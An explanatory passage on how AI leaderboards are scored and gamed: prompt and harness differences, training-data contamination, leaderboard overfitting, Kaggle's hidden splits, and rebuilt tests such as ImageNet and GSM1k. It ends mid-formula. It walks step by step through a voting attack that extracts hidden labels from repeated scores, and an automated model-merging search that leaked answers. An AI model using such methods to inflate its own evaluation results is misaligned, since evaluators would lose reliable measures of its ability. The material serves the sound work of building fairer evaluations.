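# AI leaderboards with hidden test sets, fixed prompts and compute disclosure: how they work and what they miss

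## How a leaderboard score is made and what can make it unfair

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as multiple-choice chemistry questions or software bugs to fix, with a rule for scoring the answers. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their benchmark scores. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) points out that organisations use these tables to choose models, researchers to claim records, and funding bodies to assess progress. All of these uses assume that the scores are comparable. Operators try to ensure this by hiding the test questions, running every model in the same way, and publishing how much computing each result took.

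The practice is older than language models. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has organised most of its speech and language research around shared, scored tasks since 1987, at first to guard against fraud, according to a 2011 talk abstract from AAAS, the American science association. *SuperGLUE* (2019), a benchmark of language understanding, released its test questions without the answers and let entrants submit their systems' predictions no more than twice a day or six times a month. Commercial language models are harder to test this way. Companies train them on huge crawls of the web, so the people running a test neither know nor control what the training data contained. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, treats this change as a threat to the rankings themselves. Many companies also keep their models on their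 own servers, so an outside organiser has to send the test questions there.

### From question to score

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, is one of the simplest modern benchmarks. To run it, an evaluator first puts each question into a prompt template, the fixed wording and layout that all the questions share. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares the templates in four public codebases and finds that all four differ. EleutherAI's template ends with "Let's think step by step". One of OpenAI's requires a last line with the word "Answer" and a letter, while another just asks for the letter. The codebases also have different defaults, from 0 to 1, for temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each word is.

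When the model runs, it computes how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, given the text so far. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes two ways to get an answer from this process. The evaluator can compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, or let the model write and then look for an answer in the text. The first is a different test from the second because it gives the model the point whenever the right letter is more probable than the other three, even if the most probable next token was something irrelevant.

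Evaluators now mostly let the model write out a response, then use a small program to extract the answer by searching for a pattern such as "Answer: C". If the pattern is strict, an answer in the wrong format is marked wrong even when it is correct. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI recorded average scores of 15% for Yi-34B-Chat and 13% for open-mistral-7b, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The models had often put their answers in the wrong format and received no credit for them.

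Grading is easy here because the program only has to compare the letter with the answer key and record 1 or 0. The score is the average of these marks over all tasks. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and averages the runs.

Software tasks take more steps to score. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from public Python projects, each with a description of a fault and a copy of the code. The model works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing code over many turns. To do this it needs a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that sends prompts to the model, manages its memory and tools, and collects its answers during a test. The project's own test suite then grades the solution. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a solution passes only if it fixes the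 failing tests without breaking those that already passed. It adds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Even so, people tend to read the leaderboard as a ranking of models.

Evaluators also choose how many attempts to count. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It rises with k, so pass@1 and pass@5 scores should not be listed in the same column.

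### Questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test tasks, answers or close copies in a model's training data. A contaminated model can answer from memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested for this in base models, which have finished their main training on text but not the later training that makes them assistants. It gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let the model keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the official answers, though none of this text was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, including the reference solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%.

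The experimenters then marked every leaked task as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last among four models. This correction is harsh because the model might have solved some of those tasks without memorising them. But the method also misses paraphrases in the training data, because it counts only word-for-word copies.

How much contamination changes a ranking depends on how evenly it is spread across models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared how 47 public models ranked on original questions and on paraphrases of them. The two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.997), and no model moved more than three places. But when the study added a model that researchers had deliberately trained on the test answers of GSM8K, a set of school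 mathematics problems, that model fell 17 places on the paraphrases. The public models were from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generation. The gap between ERNIE and DeepSeek suggests that contamination can be far less even among newer models, so the same stability may not hold for them.

The safeguard is a hidden test set, which consists of tasks or answers that the organiser keeps from developers and the public. These sets are rarely fully hidden when the organiser tests commercial models. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a reasoning benchmark, calls the unpublished tasks it sends to companies' servers when it tests their models a "semi-private set". Someone at the company could in principle record them.

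### A better prompt or a better harness

A comparison between two models can be unfair even when both answer the same hidden questions, because their scores also depend on the harness each one runs in. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness shifts SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined models that appear on the public SWE-bench leaderboard with at least two harnesses, and found a median gap of 15.6 percentage points between a model's best and worst harness.

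Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, doubt that such gaps are all due to the harness, because most comparisons run each combination once. They ran seven models through three widely used harnesses and repeated some runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning with nothing changed. No harness was best across all models, but some pairings mattered. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with another.

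These findings can be reconciled because leaderboard entries come from different teams at different dates, with harnesses of very uneven quality, whereas Liu and Han compared three mature products. Their result does rule out a standard correction for the harness, because its effect on the score changes with the model.

The safeguard is to use one prompt template and one harness for every model. But companies train their models in their own harnesses, and Lambert warns in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that testing a model in a different harness under-reports what it can do. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends running the same models in several harnesses and reporting how much the conclusions change.

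Even when models are tested in the same harness, differences in computing resources can affect their scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment that ran one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and changed only the limits on computing resources. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Some of the gain came from programs that no longer crashed, and some from solutions that only work with a lot of memory. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 percentage points on such benchmarks unless the operators have documented and matched the setups.

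### More computation per answer

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. Many models now have an effort setting that raises or lowers it. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) kept the model, tasks, prompts and harness fixed and changed only this setting. On the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another software benchmark, that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, the average cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24 as effort increased. The agent computed more at each step and took more steps, and it had to process the growing history again at each one.

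Models usually solve more tasks at higher effort settings, but not always. On Terminal-Bench, the same model solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort but only 73 at extra high, gaining five tasks and losing eight. With one run per setting, some of that change is chance. *PetriBench* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, found that similar effort labels stand for very different numbers of tokens in different model families, so a table in which every model runs on "high" may still compare unequal token budgets.

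As a safeguard against unequal computation, operators publish the cost per task, which is the money spent running a model on a benchmark divided by the number of tasks. This doesn't equalise computation, but it lets readers notice when one model scored two points higher than another at five times the cost. Cost is an imperfect measure of computation, since a company can cut its prices without changing how much computation the model does.

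### Contamination, overfitting and selection

Discussions of unfair leaderboards often treat three problems with different causes as one. One is contamination, in which a developer trains a model on leaked test answers. Another is leaderboard overfitting, in which gains on a leaderboard's test do not carry over to new tasks of the same kind. This can happen even if the developer never sees a test question. Suppose a developer submits a model fifty times, keeping each change that raises the score and dropping the rest. Every score reveals a little about the hidden answers, and after enough rounds the model may fit that particular test better than the skill it is meant to measure. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) looked for leaderboard overfitting in more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle.

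A developer might privately test ten equally good versions of a model and publish only the highest score. Even if the test set hasn't leaked and the developer hasn't learned from feedback, the published score is too high because the top-scoring version was probably lucky. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the winner's true ability, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

People confuse the three cases because the model's score tends to drop on new tasks in each of them, but the remedies differ. Hiding the questions stops only the first developer. A cap on submissions slows the second, and the third has to publish every trial or have the winning model retested on new tasks. Xu and colleagues point out that selection bias persists on private benchmarks, since it comes from chance in the scores and doesn't require access to the questions.

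Developers can also train a model on tasks of the same type as the test, without using the test itself. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) do not regard this as malpractice, but they show in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that it distorts comparisons between models. A model with more of this training can outrank one that would have done better had both been trained equally on such tasks.

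### How much of a lead is chance

A benchmark contains a limited number of tasks, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. If a model gets a share p of the tasks right, a single mark of 1 or 0 has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent tasks divides the variance by n, and the square root gives

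standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

When Xu and colleagues took their snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, two models were tied for first, each solving 79.2% of the 500 tasks. With p = 0.792, p(1 − p) is 0.792 × 0.208, or about 0.165. Dividing by 500 gives 0.00033, and the square root of that, the standard error, is 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, from roughly 75.6% to 82.8%.

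A one-point lead on this benchmark is a difference of five tasks. For two independent scores near 79%, the standard error of the gap between them is √2 × 1.8, or about 2.6 points. Miller recommends comparing the models task by task instead, because both tend to fail on the same hard tasks and this shared error cancels out. If their results correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the gap falls to about 1.8 points. Two equally good models would then show a gap of one point or more over half the time. A lead would need to be about 3.6 points, or 18 tasks, to pass the usual 95% test. The benchmark would need more than 6,000 tasks to establish a one-point lead at the same correlation.

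Repeating the test averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the luck in which tasks the organisers picked. In Miller's worked example, where a model's chance of solving each task is spread evenly between 0 and 1, reruns remove at most two thirds of the variance. The simple standard error formula can also understate the uncertainty when questions come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, because they are not independent. For the reading benchmark DROP, Miller found a true standard error three times the simple one. Adding more tasks also won't reveal whether one model had a better harness.

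Luck also inflates the scores at the top of the table, an effect known as the winner's curse. Xu and colleagues estimate that in a ranking of 173 models, luck added 0.9 points to the leaders' score of 79.2%. Gaps between the top models shrink as a benchmark approaches saturation, the point at which its scores no longer distinguish the best models. According to Lambert, most benchmarks saturate at 90 to 95% rather than 100% because some of the answers in the key are wrong.

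## Kaggle: what happens when a hidden test is used many times

Kaggle, founded in 2010, is an online platform that hosts machine learning competitions. An organiser supplies data and a prediction problem, such as judging the quality of photographs, and teams submit predictions repeatedly to climb a leaderboard. The most popular competitions receive tens of thousands of submissions, and Kaggle marks all of them against the same hidden answers. Kaggle publishes its submission records, so researchers can check how much reusing those answers leads to overfitting to the leaderboard.

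### A public score and a private one

Kaggle gives entrants a training set with the answers (labels) and a test set without them. It splits the test set at random into a public part and a private part. Entrants don't know which examples belong to which part, so they submit predictions for all of them. During the competition, the leaderboard shows only the scores on the public part. When the competition closes, Kaggle reveals the scores on the private part, which decide who wins. In its Photo Quality Prediction competition, the public part had 3,600 examples and the private part 8,400.

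The split protects the final ranking because no team has had feedback from the private part, but it doesn't protect the live ranking. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) notes that many posts on Kaggle's forums describe public scores that turned out to be inflated. Kaggle's main defences are to limit how often teams can submit and to round the scores. SuperGLUE also limits submissions, but it ranks entrants on the same test set that gives them feedback.

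### How scores give away hidden labels

*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) attributes leaderboard overfitting to models no longer being independent of the hidden labels. Once a team changes its model in response to a score, the new model depends slightly on those labels, so its next score on the same test is no longer a fair estimate of its ability.

Blum and Hardt give an extreme example of this with an attack that ignores the data. Suppose the public part has 4,000 yes-or-no questions.

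1. The attacker submits 400 lists of random answers. Each list gets about half of the questions right, but chance moves the scores up and down. The standard error is √(0.25/4,000), or 0.79 percentage points.
2. The attacker keeps every list that scored above 50% and flips every list that scored below it, turning each yes into a no and each no into a yes. A list that scored 49.2% becomes a list that would score 50.8%. The 400 lists now average about 50.6%.
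3. For each question, the attacker takes a majority vote of the 400 lists and submits the result.

The vote scores about 60% on the public questions. Each list now has a 50.6% chance of being right about any one of these questions, so about 202.5 of the 400 votes should be correct, compared with 200 for pure guessing. The number of correct votes varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10, so the expected number is a quarter of a standard deviation above 200. That is enough for the correct answer to win the vote about 60% of the time. The scores contain no information about new questions, so the vote gets 50% on those.

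Blum and Hardt's version is slightly weaker because it drops the low-scoring lists instead of flipping them. Its vote scores about 57%. In both versions the gain comes from combining many tiny advantages. If the attacker had picked the highest-scoring of the 400 lists, as in the winner's curse, the score would have been only about 52%.

With k submissions and n public labels, the vote's lead over guessing is roughly 0.32 × √(k/n) while the lead is small, so four times as many submissions double it. If all k models are fixed before anyone sees a score, the largest chance error among them grows much more slowly with k, in proportion to √((log k)/n).

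Rounding the scores offers little protection against the attack, which still works when reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which introduces a much smaller error. The attacker also doesn't need to know which examples are public. When Blum and Hardt simulated a competition with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of them public, the final submission did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

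*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) describes a related attack on a real competition, the Intel and MobileODT Cervical Cancer Screening contest. The contest used log-loss, which scores entrants on how much probability they give to each correct answer. By giving different examples different probabilities, an attacker can work out several labels from a single score. The attack got a perfect score in the first stage and fourth place among 848 entrants. The damage was small because Kaggle meant that stage mostly to show contestants how they were doing.

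### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, an algorithm called the Ladder, limits what the leaderboard reveals about each submission. If a new submission beats the team's previous best score by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again, and the team learns only that the new submission was not clearly better.

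This weakens the voting attack because the attacker gets very few useful lists to combine. The first few random lists may set new records, but each record makes the next one less likely, so only about log k out of k random lists change the displayed score.

The Ladder comes with a mathematical guarantee. Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard error as the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the displayed best score and the true performance of the best submission so far. True performance here means performance on unlimited new data from the same source. For a suitable margin, and with high probability,

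leaderboard error ≤ C × (log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

where C is a constant. In words, however cleverly a team uses the feedback, the score displayed for it stays close to the real ability of its best submission, and extra submissions loosen the guarantee very little. Under Kaggle's ordinary scoring, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n).

The guarantee is weak for small tests. With 4,000 labels and 400 submissions, the exact inequality behind the formula keeps the error below about 21 percentage points with 95% probability, a looser limit than the 10 points the attack gains under ordinary scoring. The guarantee is more useful with more submissions. With 4,000, the attack would reach about 79%, a gain of 29 points, while the Ladder's error bound would rise only to about 23 points. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can get the error below the order of √(log k/n). *Climbing a shaky ladder*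 (Hardt, 2017) presents a randomised version that comes closer to this limit, with an error that shrinks as 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3).

The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best submission so far. Earlier work had shown that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² submissions when each one may depend on earlier scores. The Ladder avoids this limit because it isn't designed to score every submission accurately.

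In tests, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its own margin, equal to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. When they attacked it with random lists scored on 4,000 labels, its error was no larger than expected from the luckiest of the lists submitted. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams from the Photo Quality competition, and the top ten of the private ranking stayed the same except that sixth and eighth place swapped. That competition had shown little overfitting to begin with, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does no harm to an honest ranking, while the evidence that it stops an attack comes from the test with random lists.

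One weakness is that a participant can open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if someone opens ten accounts, the organiser needs ten times as many labels. Some participants do seem to use several accounts. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) cites ToothFairy2, a dental-scan challenge that counted only each team's latest submission. Its organisers found several accounts with identical scores on many test cases, which independently trained models would not produce, and removed the duplicates.

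### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces a more general tool, Thresholdout, for checking many findings against one hidden dataset, or holdout. Thresholdout compares a model's average score on the training data with its average on the holdout. If the two are close, for example within about 0.01, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. If they are further apart, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget reaches zero.

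The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single data point can influence an answer. With this noise, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size. For leaderboards, Hardt considers the Ladder more accurate.

### Little overfitting in 120 competitions

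*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) looked for overfitting by ordinary competitors rather than deliberate cheats. It covered 120 classification competitions on Kaggle, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and compared every submission's public score with its private one. Kaggle usually splits the test set at random into public and private parts, so the two should be equally hard. If teams had overfitted to the public part, their public scores would be systematically higher than their private ones.

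They found little sign of overfitting. In the competitions scored by plain accuracy, public and private scores rose together in nearly every case. One of these competitions, on speech recognition, had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public examples, yet its public scores did not overstate the private ones. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the gaps between the two scores varied a little more but were still typically below one percentage point. In a competition run by the insurer Allstate, the best public scores were about one point too high.

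A stricter check gave a less clean result. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how large the gaps would be if each submission's test set had been split at random, and the real gaps were larger more often than chance would explain. This calculation treats submissions as independent, although many teams use the same software and make the same mistakes. On a test with 200,000 examples, it also flags gaps too small to matter.

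Most of the competitions with large gaps had obvious defects. One had only 90 public examples. Another used brain recordings from seven people and did not divide them randomly between the two parts of the test, so one part was harder than the other. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. They also doubt that restricting reuse of a test makes results more reliable, and suspect that differences between test data and new data are the bigger problem.

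These findings are compatible with the attack because ordinary teams, unlike the attacker, submit models trained on real data, and an idea that helps on the public part usually helps on the private part too. Blum and Hardt had offered another explanation, that a team that acts only on clear improvements over its previous best is in effect applying the Ladder to itself.

### Do the results apply to AI laboratories?

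An AI laboratory may test hundreds of versions of a model on the same benchmark before it releases one. Hardt warned of this in 2015 with the example of a company that checks every change to a system against one internal benchmark until the benchmark becomes unreliable. The Kaggle results are less reassuring for AI laboratories because their conditions differ from Kaggle's in several ways.

AI benchmarks are often much smaller. GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified have only a few hundred tasks each, far below the suggested 10,000. On a test with only 500 yes-or-no labels, the same 400 submissions would bring the voting attack's score to about 76%.

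Incentives also differ. A Kaggle team that overfits to the public part loses places when the private scores come out, but a laboratory that tunes a model on a benchmark and then announces its score on the same benchmark faces no such penalty. On public benchmarks, developers can also see which tasks the model failed, which gives them far more information than a single score.

Roelofs and colleagues studied competitions in which people mostly decided what to try next. A program, by contrast, can test thousands of settings and will keep any that raise the score, even if they do so only through a quirk. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked at automatic searches of this kind for smaller machine learning models. In about 40% of them, the search ended up with settings that scored best on the data used for tuning but did worse on new data than settings it had already found.

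The voting attack would be hard to use on SWE-bench Verified, because it needs random answers to be right about half the time and a random change to a program almost never fixes a bug. Nearly all random submissions would score zero and reveal nothing. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* cites theoretical work that likewise finds overfitting through test reuse is harder when each question has many possible answers.

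The Kaggle study is therefore good reason to trust a large test that people have reused in the ordinary way. It is much weaker evidence about automated searches on a few hundred tasks. Reuse remains a concern even when the tasks are hidden, since by 2024 ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to Cioppa and colleagues.

### CapBencher: a test with a maximum honest score

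The Ladder tries to prevent overfitting, and *CapBencher* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2026) proposes a way to detect it. The test's creators rewrite each question so that several answers are acceptable, then choose one at random as the official answer. Even a perfect model has no way to identify the official answer, so with L equally likely answers per question, the highest score it can legitimately get is 1/L.

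If the answer to a mathematics problem is 12, the rewritten version asks the model to solve the problem and then add or subtract 1 at random. The organiser makes the same random choice, which in this case makes 13 the official answer. A model that solves the problem will answer 11 or 13, and will be marked right half the time. On 100 such questions, a perfect model should score about 50. It would have less than a 5% chance of scoring 59 or more, so a score that high suggests that the model has learned the official answers. They may have leaked into its training data, or its developer may have inferred them from repeated scores.

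Ishida and colleagues first tested the method on leaked answers by training Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models on the rewritten benchmarks, including the official answers. The models' scores rose above the limit and stayed there. Larger models crossed it after fewer passes through the data. The method also detected models that had trained on the English version of a benchmark and were then tested in another language, which a search for copied text would miss.

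In a second experiment, Ishida and colleagues took three models with about 7 billion parameters each, which scored between 39.9% and 41.0% on a version of GSM8K with a limit of 50%. A program then merged the three into new models, using the score of each merger to choose what to try next. It received only overall scores, not whether individual answers were right. The final model scored 56.5%. Some of the rise may reflect real improvement, since a merged model can be better at mathematics than its components, but mathematical skill cannot account for a score reliably above 50%. An ordinary optimisation method had produced the same leak that Blum and Hardt described with random guesses.

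This check can miss leaks that leave a model's score below the limit. A model that can solve 60% of the original problems without leaked answers should score about 30% on the rewritten ones, so leaked answers could add almost 20 points without pushing it over the limit. For such cases, Ishida and colleagues suggest giving a trusted auditor limited access to the original answers. Organisers can also reserve the original version for a final test, much as Kaggle does with the private part of its test set.

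The random choice of answers also makes scores noisier. An organiser can still estimate how a model would have done on the original questions, but the standard error of that estimate rises from about 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points on GSM8K, and from 0.3 to 1.2 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Recovering the lost precision would take about six times as many questions for GSM8K and sixteen times as many for MMLU. Ishida and colleagues consider the extra noise small compared with the gaps between successive generations of models, but it is large relative to the one-point leads that often separate the top models on a leaderboard.

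## ImageNet and GSM1k: old tests rebuilt with new questions

Roelofs and colleagues could check Kaggle for overfitting because its organisers split each test at random and scored every submission on both parts. Most AI benchmarks have no second part, so researchers who suspect overfitting have to build a new test. They create new tasks by the original method, keep them away from developers, and run the same models on both tests.

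A model that scores 80% on the old test and 70% on the new one may have memorised some of the old questions, or its developers may have tuned it to them. The new questions may also be harder. Much of the work in a rebuild is telling these explanations apart, and the ImageNet and GSM1k rebuilds came to different conclusions.

### How Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. A neural network's success on it in 2012 set off the deep learning boom, and researchers then spent years tuning image classifiers against the same test pictures. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten categories.

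For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues went back to Flickr, the photo-sharing site the original project had used, and considered only pictures from about the same years. A Flickr search returns many irrelevant pictures, so they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to pick out the right ones, as the original project had done. Each worker saw a category's definition and a grid of 48 pictures, and selected those that belonged. At least ten workers judged each picture.

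Each grid included some pictures from the original test, which showed how often workers selected a typical ImageNet picture (71% of the time). The team chose new pictures with a similar selection rate (73%). The finished test had 10,000 pictures, ten per category.

Every model did worse on the rebuilt tests, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. When a model only had to include the right category among its top five guesses, the best model's accuracy fell by 6 points, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress.

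Yet the ranking barely changed. The leader slipped to third and the fourth-placed model moved up to first, with almost identical scores. AlexNet, the winner from 2012, was 64th on both tests. A straight line predicts a model's new ImageNet accuracy well from its old one:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

### Overfitting or harder pictures?

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

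drop = overfitting to the old test + difference in difficulty + chance

Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out. With 10,000 pictures, a 95% confidence interval extends about one percentage point either side of the score, so chance cannot explain an 11-point drop.

The slope of 1.11 means that a model that led by 10 points on the old test tended to lead by about 11 on the new one. If overfitting were the main cause, the newest models should have lost the most and their leads should have shrunk, because their developers had built on years of feedback from the same pictures.

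The evidence that the new pictures were harder comes from two more test sets that the team drew from the same pool. One took only pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and average accuracy fell by 3.2 points instead of 11.8. The other took the ten most-selected pictures in each category, and average accuracy rose by 2.1 points. All three sets had correct labels and came from Flickr, but changing the selection rule moved average accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst of the neural networks that came after AlexNet.

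A simple model of difficulty shows how scores can fall while the ranking survives. Suppose that each picture has a difficulty and each model a skill s, and that the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

Raising μ lowers every score but doesn't change the models' order. The published results fit this quite well. On the scale inside the brackets, the leading model drops by 0.36 and AlexNet by 0.31, so nearly the same shift in difficulty accounts for both. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration rather than the true explanation.

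They also concede that overfitting could have lowered every model's accuracy by a similar amount, which would leave the slope unchanged. Testing for that would require a second set of pictures drawn at random from the original collection, and they knew of none. The new pictures may be harder only for models, since people did about as well on the new pictures as on the old ones in a small CIFAR-10 experiment. Still, the selection experiment shows that difficulty alone can produce a drop this large, and no comparable evidence supports overfitting.

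### GSM1k: new arithmetic problems for language models

OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems, in 2021. By mid-2024 the top models scored over 95% on it, and many researchers suspected that some models had seen the questions in training. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, paid people about $180,000 in total to write and check new problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting test, GSM1k, which has 1,205 problems.

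Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new problem with that many steps without help from a language model. Other people solved the new problems without seeing the answers, and the team discarded any problem where their answer differed from the original. That check and a final audit cut 2,108 problems to 1,375. Because language models struggle more with large numbers, the team dropped another 170 so that the answers were similar in size to GSM8K's.

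Three checks compared the difficulty of the two sets. People who had to spot the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set may be slightly easier. In the third check, two old models that had not trained on GSM8K, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, scored similarly on both sets. That is weak evidence, at least for GPT-2, because its largest version solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set.

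The team gave every model the same prompt, which contained five solved examples from GSM8K's training questions. In the final version of the paper, the largest drop is 8 percentage points, for Yi-6B-Chat. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K at almost every size, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The strongest commercial models scored about the same on both tests.

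The table shows accuracy with the standard prompt, then the drop from GSM8K to GSM1k with that prompt and with an alternative prompt whose examples did not come from GSM8K. A minus sign means the model did better on GSM1k. Some drops differ by 0.1 from the gap between the accuracy columns because of rounding.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Drop, standard prompt (points) | Drop, alternative prompt (points) |
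|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.8 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Phi-2 and Llama 2 70B had nearly the same score on GSM8K, but on GSM1k Phi-2 lost 6.3 points and Llama 2 70B less than one. Harder questions cannot explain this difference, because they should have lowered both scores by about the same amount. On ImageNet the drop was similar for all models, which suggested that the test was the cause. The variation between models on GSM1k instead suggests that the cause was how developers had trained and chosen them.

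The pattern across model families is a better basis for a conclusion than any single model's gap. The standard error of Yi-6B-Chat's drop is about 2 points, and because the drop is the largest of 63 differences, it is probably partly due to luck. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 3.8 points higher on GSM1k, which overfitting cannot explain. Llama 3 8B's drop almost disappeared with the alternative prompt, but Zhang and colleagues report that broadly the same families overfit under both prompts.

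### Had the models memorised GSM8K?

Zhang and colleagues looked for memorisation by measuring how probable each model finds the text of the GSM8K test questions. A model that has seen a passage in training tends to assign its words a higher probability. For a text with c characters, the measure is

(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where each xᵢ is a token and p is the probability that the model gives it after the preceding ones. Dividing by the number of characters makes models that cut text into different tokens comparable.

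Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K questions also tended to have larger drops on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.36. This suggests that memorisation played some part, but several models don't fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it assigned the questions relatively low probability. The Llemma models assigned them very high probability, yet their scores hardly dropped. Llemma's developers had published its training data and found a small number of GSM8K problems in it, so a little contamination does not necessarily inflate a score.

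The paper suggests two other possible causes of overfitting, neither of which requires the model to have seen a test question. Developers may have trained on problems very similar to GSM8K's, or saved many versions of a model during training and released the one that did best on GSM8K.

The strongest models may also have shown no drop because their developers removed test questions more carefully, or because the models are good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a rebuilt test is a poor way to detect contamination in models that can easily solve its problems. Even the overfitted models had learned some arithmetic.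 Phi-2, for example, still solved half of the new problems.

### ArxivRoll: new questions every six months

A rebuilt test can leak as soon as researchers use it. To test commercial models, Scale AI had to send GSM1k to the companies' servers, so it held back a few finished problems in case the rest leaked. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the test regularly instead in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* Their system, ArxivRoll, generates questions from recent papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work. It uses each set for one round of testing, then publishes and retires it.

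A program writes the questions, which ask a model to put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps with the right sentences, or choose the passage that comes next. This makes fresh questions cheap, but they are not a rebuild of any older test. ArxivRoll compares a model's results on them with its results on public benchmarks such as MMLU. The comparison rests on a ratio,

(P − Q)/(P + Q)

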